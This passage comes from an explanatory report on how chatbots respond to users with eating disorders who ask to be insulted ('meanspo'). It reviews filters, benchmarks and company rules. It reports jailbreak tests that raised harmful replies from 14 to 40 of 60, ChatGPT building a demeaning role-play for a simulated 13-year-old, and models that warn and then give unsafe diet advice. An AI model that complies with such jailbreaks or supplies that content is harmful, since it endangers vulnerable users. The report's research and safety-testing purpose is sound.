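Developers can narrow these gaps. Meta lets them write their own descriptions of Llama Guard's categories, so a companion app's developers could add a rule against shaming users about food if they anticipated the problem. Companies may also run unpublished filters on their own chatbots. Winecoff and Klyman say moderation tools, including Google's, can detect content that encourages disordered eating but often miss subtler signs that matter clinically.

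The categories also affect what developers test. MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, included eating disorders in its first safety benchmark, but only where content enabled, encouraged or endorsed intentional self-harm. Winecoff and Klyman point out that the benchmark explicitly excluded dieting advice and negative body image, although both are well-documented risk factors for eating disorders. A model could therefore have passed that part of the benchmark while agreeing with users' negative views of their bodies.

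Filters can inherit the same limits. Microsoft says Meta based Llama Guard 3's categories on MLCommons' list of 13 hazards. Llama Guard 4's definition of self-harm closely follows the benchmark's wording and doesn't mention negative body image. Judging by its name, Llama Guard's category for specialised advice might cover some dieting advice. Placing eating disorders under self-harm also makes test results harder to interpret, because a good score could come mostly from questions about suicide and show little about how a model handles eating disorders.

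### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Winecoff and Klyman began from a mismatch. Existing checks concentrated on replies that openly promote disordered eating, while clinicians also worry about small influences that add up. The researchers interviewed their 15 experts for 30 to 60 minutes each, grouped the answers into themes and asked the experts to comment on a draft. The result was a taxonomy of seven kinds of risk:

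- general advice about diet and health
- encouragement of disordered behaviour
- help with hiding symptoms
- thinspiration
- reinforcement of negative self-beliefs and comparisons
- excessive focus on the body
- narrow or biased views of who has eating disorders

The taxonomy's examples of thinspiration are mostly idealised bodies and diets, so the category of negative self-beliefs describes meanspo better. It covers replies that confirm a user's distorted self-image, dwell on their mistakes, compare them with other people, or rate their looks or intelligence, and a coach persona might do all of these.

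The experts described two habits of thought that make such replies dangerous. Some people feel they have worth only while they meet a standard, such as a grade or a weight. Many people with eating disorders are also perfectionists who see anything short of complete success as failure. Praising someone like this for meeting a strict goal can also do harm, because it reinforces the idea that the goal is what counts. Clinicians told Winecoff and Klyman that they sometimes avoid group therapy, especially for adolescents, because patients may compete to be the sickest. A chatbot can also give users a standard they fail to meet, even though it isn't a rival.

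A chatbot can also echo a user's self-criticism without insulting them and draw them into what psychologists call co-rumination, in which each reply returns to the user's last complaint and gives them more to brood on.

Winecoff and Klyman give several reasons why filters struggle with this kind of harm. Classifiers that check for particular topics have no definite topic to look for, because a user can feel like a failure over an exam as easily as over lunch. Each exchange may also look harmless while the damage builds up over many of them. To detect that damage, a system would have to follow changes in the user's mood or thinking over time, but software for detecting emotions is unreliable and raises ethical and legal problems. The system would also have to store more of what people say in private.

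They also describe a chatbot that shows how friendly words can conceal the problem. It followed rules that clinicians had helped write, rather than using a language model. It asked users to name something they appreciated about themselves and praised every answer, including those that named a visible effect of being ill. A list of forbidden words would have been little use, because neither the question nor the praise was harmful in itself. The team found the fault by reading real conversations.

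Pucci and colleagues built this dependence on context into their tests. They wrote 11,712 prompts, each combining a statement about the user or their situation with a request, and labeled each part separately as neutral or risky. An ordinary question about food becomes risky when it follows a disclosure of anorexia. A classifier that receives only today's question will miss the risk if the user disclosed the anorexia last week.

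These arguments apply best to gentle reinforcement. Openly abusive meanspo should be easier to catch, because the abuse is in the reply itself. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that software can recognise this kind of harm in a single exchange. They turned the seven categories into grading rules and had Claude, Anthropic's model, apply them to other models' replies. A clinician graded 90 of the same replies. On a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, agreement was highest for negative self-beliefs, at 0.82, and was 0.62 for help with hiding symptoms.

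Their grading rules also work better than the word "harassment" when the user has consented. A reply's grade depends on its likely effect on a vulnerable person, whatever its tone or stated purpose, and a disclaimer doesn't excuse harmful advice. Under rules like these, it wouldn't matter that the user had asked for the insult.

But the forum questions that Wang and colleagues used didn't ask for insults, and only one clinician checked the grades. Across all categories, Claude rated 18% of replies as less risky than the clinician did and only 7% as more risky, so a filter built this way might be too lenient. Claude may also be too large for a company to want to run on every message. The version of Llama Guard that Microsoft describes has only about a billion parameters.

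Winecoff and Klyman describe seven ways chatbots can fail and give a few examples from public systems, including one from December 2025 in which Grok encouraged a user to keep dwelling on negative interpretations of an interaction. They didn't measure how often any of these failures happens, so their taxonomy is best read as a list of things to test.

### Spellings that change

Some filters depend on a list of words, so users can evade them by using different words. The best-known case began in 2012, when Instagram stopped showing search results for some hashtags that pro-eating-disorder communities used. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) summarises a study of 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, which found that people largely stopped using the banned tags and invented near-copies. The 17 tags that Instagram had restricted or put behind a warning had an average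 of about 40 variants each.

Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, used the same collection to measure how far the spellings moved from the original tags. They counted the fewest letters that had to be added, removed or replaced to turn the original tag into the variant. Variants became more common over time, especially those three or four changes away from the original. About half of the 2.4 million posts they examined contained a variant and none of the original tags, so a filter that checked only for the originals would have missed them. Some variants that differed by one letter were ordinary plurals or related words rather than attempts at evasion.

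Newcomers drove the change, using the most altered spellings in their first weeks of posting, particularly if they went on to stay for a long time, and gradually using them less. Stewart and colleagues suggest that the spellings became a community practice as well as a way around the ban. They found no such rapid growth on Twitter, their comparison platform, which makes it more likely that Instagram's restrictions were the cause, although the two platforms differed in other ways.

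Georgia Tech researchers go further and conclude that Instagram's ban made things worse, because posts with the new tags received 15–30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals. Posts with the new tags also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often. But the ban may simply have left the most committed members using those tags. Stewart and colleagues accounted for differences in members' popularity and still found more likes on posts with more heavily altered spellings. Neither comparison shows what would have happened if Instagram had done nothing.

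Modern software handles misspellings better. The TikTok study *Blurring the Boundaries* used a program that matches tags by similarity and can therefore find spellings missing from a fixed list. Users can respond by dropping the words altogether. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) reported that people had begun to post without hashtags or other written clues, which made it even harder to decide whether a post promoted an eating disorder. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) found that TikTok had blocked some tags but missed another whose videos glorified eating disorders, partly through dark humour.

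Coded words don't reliably indicate harm, either. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* used GPT-4 to summarise the descriptions of TikTok videos whose tags were disguised to avoid moderation. Many of the summaries were about recovery. People who are getting better apparently disguise their words too, perhaps because they expect the platform to remove anything on the subject.

A hashtag has to be recognisable to other members, or nobody will find the post. Someone talking privately to a chatbot doesn't need to be found, and may ask for harshness without using any of the community's slang. Better detection of coded spellings would therefore help most with public characters, whose creators want people to find them.

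### What stricter filters remove

Requests for meanspo are rare, so a filter strict enough to catch most of them can block many more harmless messages than harmful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 messages about food and bodies ask for meanspo. A filter that catches 90 of them and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest will also stop 495 harmless messages. About 85% of the messages it blocks will be harmless, and many of those could come from people describing their own illness.

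Such mistakes have already harmed people on social networks. For *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation* (2020), Feuston, Taylor and Piper spent two years observing online communities and interviewed 20 people with current or past eating disorders whose posts had been removed by platforms. These people lost the support of others and writing they had kept for self-reflection, and had to rebuild what they could. Some opened new accounts or formed splinter groups. Winecoff and Klyman, summarising the study, add that people felt erased, and that losing posts meant for support could make recovery harder. The study interviewed only people who had lost posts, so it can't show how often this happens or whether the removals also protected anyone.

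Some evidence suggests that bans leave people more isolated, but it concerns a different kind of site. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs*, an article mainly about violent extremism, cites research concluding that censoring pro-eating-disorder websites isolates people who are ill. It also describes a survey of families of patients aged 10 to 22, in which 35.5% of the patients had visited pro-eating-disorder sites and 25% had visited both those and recovery sites. About 70% of the patients who visited the harmful sites had therefore also visited recovery sites. A company that assumes everyone who uses the community's language opposes recovery will often be wrong.

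Recovery communities aren't always safe. Jones, Blodgett Salafia and Leonard (2022), in *Users’ perceptions of how an unmoderated eating disorder community*, surveyed 29 people in the recovery community on Tumblr. Respondents described acceptance and encouragement, but also competition and comparison. Leaving all posts up also does harm, as it did in the closed pro-anorexia circles on Twitter.

The hardest mistakes for a filter to avoid may involve people who repeat abuse in order to resist it. A person in recovery might type out what their inner voice says and ask for help answering it. In avatar therapy, software speaks such words on purpose. A classifier that reads one line at a time could mistake either for meanspo.

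## What tests of chatbots have found

Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly tested how chatbots respond to people with eating disorders. The tests mostly checked whether a chatbot would give dangerous diet advice or help someone hide an illness, so what they show about meanspo depends on what the users in each test asked for.

### What the tests asked

The Center for Countering Digital Hate published all 20 text prompts from its 2023 test, and none requests insults. The prompts request restrictive diets, extreme ways of losing weight, help with concealment, and websites that support anorexia. The group's larger test, *Fake Friend* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2025), covered only ChatGPT. In one of its 20 eating disorder prompts, the user tells the chatbot to be harsh with them about losing weight, which is close to requesting a coach persona.

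Pucci and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user asks for meal plans or permission to eat particular foods. Asking permission gives a chatbot some of a coach's authority over meals, but the user never asks it to be unkind. Wang and colleagues chose forum posts whose writers wanted help, information or advice. They haven't released the posts because reading them could harm vulnerable people, so outsiders can't check whether any writers also wanted harshness.

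mPACT, a benchmark from the company mpathic (2026), uses whole conversations written by clinicians, with users who range from mildly affected to very ill. In *Generative AI for eating disorders*, Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) had four AI models answer Reddit posts as a supportive peer would.

These tests can show whether a chatbot detects that a user may be ill and whether it goes along with a harmful goal. They don't directly measure whether it will insult a user who asks for insults, though a chatbot that fails both kinds of test seems more likely to.

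### Two tests by a campaign group

The 2023 test is now mainly of historical interest. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 14 of 60 chatbot replies harmful (23%). It then repeated the prompts with "jailbreaks", instructions that get around a chatbot's safety training, usually by giving it characteristics to adopt, and found 40 of 60 replies harmful.

| Chatbot | Harmful replies to plain prompts | Harmful replies with jailbreaks |
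|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Google's Bard | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Snapchat's My AI | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

My AI's results matter most for meanspo, because a jailbreak of this kind works much like a harmful persona. My AI would have seemed safe if tested only with the plain prompts. Bard gave two fewer harmful replies with jailbreaks than without, but each prompt was tried only once, so the difference could easily be chance. Of the harmful replies, 94% also warned the user of the danger.

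For *Fake Friend*, the Center created ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, one of whom was preoccupied with losing weight. Researchers chatted from each account for up to two hours, using 20 prompts and following up on some of ChatGPT's suggestions. They then sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times to a closely matching version of the model through OpenAI's service for developers.

Researchers read the 1,200 replies and labelled 53% harmful. Prompts about eating disorders drew the highest share of harmful replies, 264 of 400 (66%), compared with 50% for drugs and alcohol and 44% for suicide and self-harm.

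The Center for Countering Digital Hate concludes that ChatGPT had not become safer on eating disorders since 2023, when 41% of prompts produced harmful content. But that 41% covers all 180 outputs in the 2023 test, including pictures from image generators and replies to jailbreaks. ChatGPT's own rate for plain prompts was 20%. That rate can't be fairly compared with the later test's 66% either, because the two tests used different prompts.

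Twenty of the 400 eating disorder replies answered the request for harshness. The Center doesn't print any of them or give a separate result for that prompt, but they could have had little effect on the overall rate of 66%. The rate for the other prompts was 64% if all 20 were harmful and 69% if none were. The 66% therefore mainly measures how ChatGPT answered prompts about diets and concealment.

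The Center's definition of harm is also poorly suited to meanspo. Researchers labelled a reply harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. An insult can do that, but someone applying the definition might well judge a reply harmless if it mocked the user but gave no instructions.

None of the ChatGPT replies about eating disorders printed in *Fake Friend* shames the invented teenager. They are mostly friendly and helpful in tone, which is part of what makes them dangerous. The report's opening content warning lists fat-shaming among its themes, but this may refer to the prompt that asks for harshness, or to something the Center chose not to print.

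The published reply closest to meanspo came from a role-play. Within nine minutes, with the researcher largely following its suggestions, ChatGPT had given the 13-year-old a demeaning character to play, whose slogan made not eating part of her appeal. The reply is degrading, but it glamorizes not eating rather than shaming the user for eating, so it fits thinspiration better than meanspo.

The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the Center's conversations with ChatGPT, according to PBS, so the examples don't rest on the Center's word alone. Only the Center's researchers labelled the 1,200 replies. A second researcher checked the labels and a third helped to settle disagreements, but all of them worked for the Center, which campaigns for regulation of these products.

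Conversations were riskier than isolated messages. In the teenagers' accounts, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful reply. Through the service for developers, only 36 did, even though each prompt was sent 20 times. The Center suggests that hidden instructions in the ChatGPT app may make it more compliant. But its researchers also kept trying when ChatGPT refused them in conversation, which could explain the gap by itself. Either way, a test that sends one message and stops probably underestimates how much harmful content a persistent user can get.

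*Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), a summary on the Center for Countering Digital Hate's website, says that the failures are "not a random bug" and attributes them to features designed to create an emotional connection. That may be right, but the test measured only what ChatGPT wrote, so it can't establish the cause.

### What a clinician thought of the advice

In their 11,712 prompts, Pucci and colleagues paired neutral or risky statements about the user with neutral or risky requests. A risky statement might be that the user has an eating disorder, and a risky request might be for a severely restrictive meal plan.

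The researchers sent each prompt on its own to three small models released in 2024, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). GLM-5.2, the largest model Wang and colleagues tested, has 753 billion. The results are therefore a poor guide to the leading chatbots of late 2026, though people can still download small models and build companions with them.

An eating disorder clinician who co-wrote the paper rated 268 of the replies as safe or unsafe. The table shows the share of advice the clinician considered unsafe, excluding complete refusals.

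| Statement about the user | Request | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 4% | 32% | 30% |
| Neutral | Risky | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Risky | Neutral | 91% | No advice given | 67% |
| Risky | Risky | 68% | 0% | 90% |

In their summary of these results, Pucci and colleagues say that up to about 30% of replies to neutral requests were unsafe, rising to 68.2% in risky contexts. The 68.2% matches one cell of the table, in which 15 of Qwen's 22 replies were unsafe. It is not an average, and Qwen's rate was higher when an ordinary question followed a risky statement. Each cell is based on only 21 to 23 replies, and fewer where a model often refused, so small differences between cells mean little.

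The row most relevant to meanspo may be the one in which a user gives no sign of illness but makes a risky request, much like someone who asks for "tough love" about a diet without mentioning an eating disorder. In that row, 71% of each model's advice was unsafe, even though the request alone should have prompted caution.

The researchers also used a program to search every reply for refusal phrases. No model refused consistently when the statement, the request or both were risky. When both were risky, the program found outright refusals in 70% of Qwen's replies, 83% of Gemma's and 97% of Llama's.

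These counts are hard to reconcile with the clinician's sample. At the program's rate, about 15 of Qwen's 22 replies in the sample should have been refusals, but all 22 gave advice. For Llama, the program's rate implies about one reply with advice among 23, while the published percentages imply at least ten. Pucci and colleagues say their hand-labelled replies followed the same trend as the automatic count. Even so, either the sample overrepresented replies that gave advice or the program misclassified some cautious replies as refusals. If the program was wrong, the models were less careful than its figures suggest.

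The study's title refers to "food noise", meaning persistent, unwanted thoughts about food. The researchers looked for words that might provoke such thoughts and found them in nearly all the replies that complied with a request, including replies to neutral requests. But their word lists include "fresh", "apple" and "vegetables", and a chatbot could hardly suggest a meal without such words. The clinician's ratings are better evidence of danger than the word matches. They also show that a chatbot can give unsafe advice without using a harsh word.

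### How an average can hide an insult

Wang and colleagues tested newer models and used questions from real people. They gave GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 each of the 97 forum questions alone, then again with each of 16 invented user profiles. That made 1,649 replies per model. Claude then graded every reply in the seven categories from Winecoff and Klyman.

In each category, a reply earned 2 points for low risk, 1 for medium and 0 for high. Its safety score was the total divided by the maximum:

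safety score = (s1 + s2 + … + s7) / 14

Here s1 to s7 are the points for the seven categories. The researchers left the very few outright refusals out of the score.

The category closest to meanspo is the reinforcement of negative self-beliefs. A reply that is high-risk in that category and low-risk in every other earns 12 of the 14 points, or 86%. With access to a user profile, GLM averaged 82.8%, Gemma 79.5% and Qwen 67.7%. A reply that agreed with a user's self-disgust could therefore score higher than the average reply from GLM, the safest model.

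An openly abusive reply would probably lose points in other categories too. If it also encouraged restriction and treated thinness as something the user had to earn, it could be high-risk in three categories and score 8/14, or 57%. But averaging over many replies would still hide the failure. If one reply in 20 failed only on negative self-beliefs and the other 19 were perfect, the model's average would be 99.3%.

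This is a weakness of the summary score more than of the grading. Wang and colleagues also publish results for each category, in which the models did best at declining to help with concealment and worst on general health advice and on encouraging disordered behaviour. For meanspo, a more useful measure would be how often replies were high-risk for negative self-beliefs after a user had asked for harshness. If researchers want one number per reply, they could use its lowest category rating, which would give the cruel reply in the example a zero.

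High-risk ratings were about twice as common when the models saw only the question as when they also saw a profile. Adding any profile raised the average score by 6 to 8 points, and profiles that stated an eating disorder raised it more. The models evidently failed to detect or act on many of the hints of illness in the questions.

One category, narrow views of eating disorders, got worse when the profile disclosed an illness. It includes mistaken ideas about who gets eating disorders and which experiences count as real illness. The models became more careful with their advice but often left such ideas unchallenged. That could matter a great deal to someone who believes they aren't ill enough to deserve help, a belief that meanspo exploits.

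### Who gets the safer answer

Wang and colleagues also used the profiles to test whether models protect some people better than others. Each profile gave two of three characteristics: race, gender and body size. The researchers paired every profile with the same 97 questions, so they could change one characteristic and compare the scores.

Body size made by far the largest difference. Replies to users with larger bodies scored about 15 points lower than replies to very thin users for GLM and Gemma, and 25 points lower for Qwen. Women got safer replies than men, and white users got safer replies than Black or Asian users, but these gaps were generally under 5 points. The models treated Black and Asian users about equally.

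The pattern fits a stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin white women. It doesn't prove that the models learned the stereotype, and part of the body-size gap may have a medical explanation. The thin profiles described people who were already severely underweight and wanted to lose more, an obvious emergency, while some of the larger-bodied profiles had goals that could pass for ordinary dieting. Extra caution with the first group is reasonable, but it is wrong to be less careful with a larger person who asks the same question in the same words, because that person may be restricting just as dangerously.

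A chatbot that treats a larger body as reason enough to diet may also treat shame as a reasonable way to motivate a user who asks for meanspo. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, but larger women in the survey by Dalley and colleagues tended to report more body shame, so the users whom chatbots protect less may be especially likely to suffer from the insults.

The small models tested by Pucci and colleagues tended to give weaker protection to users who named a less widely known eating disorder, and their safety also varied with the user's gender. In an experiment by McCalla and colleagues, described by Wang and colleagues, changing a patient's demographic details altered AI diagnoses of anorexia even though the symptoms stayed the same. The experiment tested diagnosis rather than conversation, but a model that doesn't recognise an illness may also be less likely to respond safely to someone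 who has it.

### How far to trust an AI judge

Wang and colleagues had Claude grade nearly 5,000 replies in seven categories each, more than a clinician could easily grade. The results therefore depend on whether Claude grades as a clinician would. A clinician who checked 90 of the replies agreed exactly with Claude in 74% of 628 ratings. The clinician rated the risk higher than Claude did in 18% of ratings and lower in 7%.

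If every disagreement were by one level, Claude's leniency would add roughly 0.11 points per category on average (0.18 minus 0.07). Each category is worth 2 points, so the safety scores would be 5 or 6 percentage points too high. That is small compared with the gaps for body size, but about as large as the gaps for race and gender.

If Claude graded every reply equally leniently, all the scores would rise but the gaps between users would stay the same. The gaps would be wrong only if its leniency varied with the user's profile. The 90 replies the clinician checked all came from tests without profiles, so that check can't show whether it did. Claude was given the profiles when it graded the rest, and its grades may reflect the same stereotype as the replies. In that case it would probably underestimate the danger to larger users, making the reported gap smaller than the true one.

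Claude also had more information than the clinician, who saw only the reply and not the original post. The danger of a reply often depends on the question, so some of their disagreements may reflect this difference rather than an error. Wang and colleagues recommend using several clinicians in future and checking how well they agree.

Claude agreed closely with the clinician on negative self-beliefs, which is encouraging, but a judge that detects unrequested cruelty might still rate an insult as good role-play when the user has asked for it. Researchers would need to test this separately, using replies that specialists have already graded.

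### Longer conversations written by clinicians

mPACT avoids two of these problems, because it uses conversations instead of single questions and human evaluators instead of an AI judge. According to Wang and colleagues, the evaluators consider whether a model detects the risk, understands how serious it is and responds with suitable guidance. Separating these steps is useful. A chatbot can notice that a user is unwell and still respond badly, and a single safety score doesn't show which step went wrong.

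The company tested six major models. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), they mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but had more trouble when signs of risk were subtle or emerged over a long conversation. For the suicide benchmark, 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role-plays of 10 to 15 turns each. The technology news site GeekWire reports that the models did best on suicide, which implies that they handled eating disorders less well.

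mpathic works directly with leading AI labs. It therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with companies whose models it may be grading, and also a reason to show that those models need more help from clinicians. These interests pull in different directions and don't make the results wrong, but a replication by researchers without such ties would be more convincing.

Grin Lord, the psychologist who runs mpathic, told GeekWire that people seldom say they are at risk and more often show it through their behaviour over time. A request for meanspo only partly fits that description, because the user openly asks for harshness but may reveal the illness behind the request gradually, through remarks about meals or guilt. A chatbot that detects those remarks and connects them with the request would have enough information to refuse to insult the user.

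Wang and colleagues also considered testing longer conversations. In their pilot experiments, the AI models playing the users drifted from the original question, which made it hard to tell whether a profile or the change of subject had affected the replies. The researchers therefore used single questions, and they acknowledge that their results may make the models look safer than they are in everyday use. However, the simulations by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues showed that longer conversations don't always make models less safe.

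### Human replies and real patients

A bad chatbot reply may still be better than what the user would have found elsewhere. Yim and colleagues collected 3,634 Reddit posts about eating disorders from before the Covid pandemic, and the 22,359 replies people had written. They had versions of GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral answer the same posts, then compared the language of the human and AI replies. Wang and colleagues report that the two differed in length, politeness, empathy and variety.

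Clinicians also read 100 of the AI replies and found some that reinforced disordered eating, gave overgeneralised health advice, showed bias or missed the emotional point of a post. These failures occurred even though the researchers had told the models to act as supportive peers. Because of that instruction, the study is weak evidence of what the models would write if a user asked them to be cruel.

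The clinical review by Yim and colleagues covered only AI replies, so it can't show whether the human replies were more or less harmful. That comparison would be especially useful for meanspo because people on some forums willingly supply insults. A chatbot that occasionally gives poor diet advice might be safer than those people, but one that supplies insults at any hour might be worse.

None of these tests measured what happened to anyone afterwards. Most of the users were invented, and the people who wrote the forum and Reddit posts never took part in the tests. The Center's figure of 66% harmful replies is the share that researchers thought could lead to harm. How many people are hurt also depends on how many make such requests, whether they act on the answers, and what they would have done without a chatbot.

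The field study that Winecoff and Klyman describe involved patients, but it lasted ten days, which is too short to show whether an eating disorder is getting better or worse. None of the participants questioned the chatbot's mistakes, so their satisfaction with it is weak evidence that its replies were safe.

Researchers could study outcomes by following people who already ask chatbots for harsh treatment, as Feldhege and colleagues did with members of the Reddit forum. Such a study would have the same difficulty separating cause from effect.

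## How a chatbot should answer, and who sets the rules

People disagree about whether an adult's request is enough to justify a chatbot insulting them. This matters most when the adult may have an eating disorder but hasn't said so.

### The case for letting adults ask

In *Antagonistic AI*, Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) object to the assumption that a good AI is always compliant. They consider systems that are rude, confrontational or interrupt users, and suggest that these might help some users question their own assumptions, become more resilient or learn to set boundaries. Their argument draws partly on a workshop in which participants invented fictional technologies, which shows what people can imagine being useful but not whether a hostile chatbot helps anyone.

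Everyday examples support the argument better than the workshop does. Adults hire strict trainers and pay editors to criticise their work harshly, and nobody requires a psychiatric assessment first. Many people who want tough love about a diet have no eating disorder, and a chatbot that treats them all as patients is patronising. This treatment may be worse for someone who does have one. People who have been through treatment may already feel that others dismiss whatever they say as a symptom, and they won't want a chatbot to do the same.

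Refusal can also backfire, because the user can turn instead to a character platform, a model they run on their own computer, or a human coach, who could be the most dangerous of the three.

Cai and colleagues defend antagonism within limits. They say a responsible designer has to get consent, context and framing right, and meanspo does badly on all three. The user consents at the start, but a coach that treats stopping as weakness makes that consent hard to withdraw. The context is often a person alone after a meal. As for framing, a comic roast works because both sides know it exaggerates, but someone who asks for meanspo may believe every word.

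### The case that the illness is asking

Those on the other side say that consent carries less weight when an illness has shaped the wish behind it. Tan, Hope and Stewart (2003), in *Competence to refuse treatment in anorexia nervosa*, interviewed ten young patients and gave them a standard test of their ability to make treatment decisions. The patients generally did well, and they understood their illness and could reason about it. But some described values that the illness seemed to have altered, so that being thin mattered more to them than the risk of dying.

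If that is right, a chatbot can't settle the matter by asking whether the user understands the dangers, because many would truthfully say yes. The comparison with a strict trainer is also weaker, because a trainer can see the client and is supposed to stop when the client gets hurt.

Defenders of autonomy reasonably reply that unusual values don't make someone incompetent. Mountaineers and people who fast for religious reasons also accept risks that others find baffling. If every wish that fits the illness counts as a symptom, patients have no way to defend those wishes. A chatbot also can't assess anyone's capacity from a few messages.

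This reply is a good argument against a chatbot that diagnoses adults, bans them or refuses to discuss food with them. It is a much weaker argument that the chatbot should supply the abuse. Like a friend who won't call someone names, a chatbot that declines leaves the user free to diet, leave or ask elsewhere. It therefore needs only a decent reason to decline, not the strong justification it would need to override the user's choice.

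Uncertainty about who is asking supplies one. Let p be the probability that the user has an eating disorder, H the harm of insulting someone who has one, and C the cost of disappointing someone who doesn't. Let R be the harm that a refusal does to a user who is ill, for instance by sending them to a worse coach. Declining is then the better policy when

p × (H − R) > (1 − p) × C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 1, H is 20 and R is 0. The chatbot should then decline if p is above 1/21, or about 5%. The value of p is surely higher than that when a user asks to be shamed out of eating, but it is lower when a user asks for merciless comments on a short story. If R rises to 15, the threshold becomes 1/6, or about 17%, and if refusal does as much harm as the insult, declining protects nobody.

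So R matters most, but nobody seems to have measured it for meanspo. The chatbot can influence it, though, because a curt refusal gives the user a reason to go elsewhere, while a good one may keep them in the conversation.

### What a good reply contains

Clinicians have long taught families how to talk to someone with an eating disorder, and much of that advice also applies to chatbots. In the New Maudsley method, which the psychiatrist Janet Treasure and her colleagues developed for carers, the types of response have animal names. The rhinoceros charges in and argues. The kangaroo keeps the person in its pouch, shielded from everything, including the consequences of the illness. Families learn to act more like a dolphin, which swims alongside and sometimes gives a nudge.

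A chatbot asked for meanspo should refuse without ending the conversation, and respond to whatever made the person want the abuse. It should leave out numbers and comments on the person's body, including kind ones, because even a compliment keeps the conversation focused on appearance. Reassuring the person about a meal is risky too, because the relief soon fades and they ask again.

Take an invented case. A woman has been chatting with an assistant about work and mentioned that she is close to her sister. Late in the evening she writes that she ate more than she had planned and is disgusted with herself. She asks the chatbot to be harsh enough that it won't happen again tomorrow. A good reply might read:

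> I don't want to be harsh with you. Tonight sounds miserable, and I'd guess you've been hard on yourself already. What worries you most about tomorrow? We can also leave food out of it for a while, if you'd rather just have company. Does your sister know that evenings get like this? If it's difficult to bring up, I could help you write her a couple of lines, or work out what to tell a doctor.

In the first sentence, the chatbot refuses to speak to her in that way but leaves the subject open. Its guess about self-criticism is tentative, so she can correct it, and it asks her what she thinks the harshness would prevent. It doesn't tell her that she ate a normal amount or looks fine, nor does it say that she has an eating disorder, which it can't know. When it suggests help, it refers to someone she has mentioned and offers to make the next step easier.

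In a flat refusal, the chatbot would say it can't help and give a helpline number. That is safer than insulting the user, but she has just admitted something she is ashamed of, and the reply could easily confirm that it was too shameful to discuss. She would also learn to leave out the part about disgust next time, which would make it harder to recognise that she is at risk.

Warning the user and then complying looks more caring but is worse. The chatbot would say that shame can be harmful, mention professional support, and then berate her as asked. Two of the three models Lee tested did much the same about weight loss. With meanspo, the insult is also likely to affect her more than the warning, because she asked for the insult and already half believes it.

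If she asks again, the chatbot can decline in fewer words and continue the conversation. If she has set up a coach persona, the chatbot should step out of character to answer, because concern in a drill sergeant's voice may sound like part of the role-play. If she mentions fainting, chest pain or thoughts of suicide, the chatbot should drop the gentle pace and tell her plainly that she needs medical or crisis help now, and how to reach it.

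A chatbot that stays in the conversation and is always kind could become the only thing she talks to, so the reply mentions her sister. No trial seems to have compared such replies with refusals, so the case for them rests on clinical judgment and on patients' memories of being confronted in a caring way.

### What the companies have written down

AI companies usually write separate rules on eating disorders and on harshness that users ask for, and a request for meanspo falls under both.

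OpenAI's main text is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a formal framework for how the company's models behave. The aims at the start of the *Model Spec* (2025) include empowering users and preventing serious harm to them, and these aims conflict when a user asks for meanspo. The 2025 version lets users ask for insults aimed at themselves, as in a comic roast, but the model may decline if the request becomes harmful, for example by encouraging self-harm. This is a sensible default, but it works only if the model recognises that a request for motivation is no longer a joke.

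OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to use its services to promote or facilitate disordered eating. They also forbid shaming a minor's body type or appearance, so an insult about a 15-year-old's body breaks the policy even if it never mentions food. If an adult has asked for the insult, someone would have to argue that it promotes disordered eating or counts as harassment to show that it breaks the policy.

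OpenAI says its principles for users under 18 also guide the model to take extra care with body image, disordered eating and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. Such requests matter here because secrecy is a large part of eating disorders. The protections apply to users who say they are under 18 when they sign up, and also through parental controls, so a teenager who lies about their age could miss them.

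Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, lets users ask for blunt or harsh feedback. But in the system prompts it published for its own Claude apps in 2025, Anthropic told Claude not to encourage unhealthy approaches to eating or exercise, or highly negative self-talk, and not to write material that reinforces such behaviour even when the user requests it. Of the company rules described here, this comes closest to a rule against meanspo, because it covers self-contempt as well as dieting. However, a company that builds a companion on Claude writes its own system prompt, which may contain no such rule.

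Other companies' rules contain less about harshness. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app list eating disorders under self-harm, among the dangerous activities Gemini shouldn't encourage. Meta said in August 2025 that it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with teenagers, and to direct them to expert resources. Meta's approach prevents the worst replies, but it is close to the flat refusal that clinicians would want to improve on. Character.AI, which had removed some coaches after journalists asked about them, restricted children the most. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters, while still allowing adults to have them.

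A model may not follow its company's written rules. Pucci and colleagues got unsafe advice even from models whose developers had trained them to refuse. The place to look for evidence about a particular model is its system card, a report on the tests that the company ran before release. In a card from June 2026, Anthropic gives disordered eating its own section within the mental health evaluations, next to one on suicide and self-harm, which avoids the ambiguity of a single self-harm score. Such a test would provide evidence about meanspo only if it included users who ask for abuse, and the section heading doesn't show whether it did.

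### The Tessa case

Tessa, the chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association withdrew in 2023, shows the risk of relying on clinical design alone. Eating disorder researchers had built it to deliver a prevention programme through prewritten replies. In a randomised trial of 700 at-risk women, published in 2022, those who used Tessa became less preoccupied with their weight and shape than those on a waiting list.

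The company that ran the chatbot later added generative AI, which let it compose answers that no clinician had written. Users then reported that it was recommending weight loss to people who had come for help with an eating disorder, and the charity took it down. The good trial result came from the earlier software, before generative AI was added.

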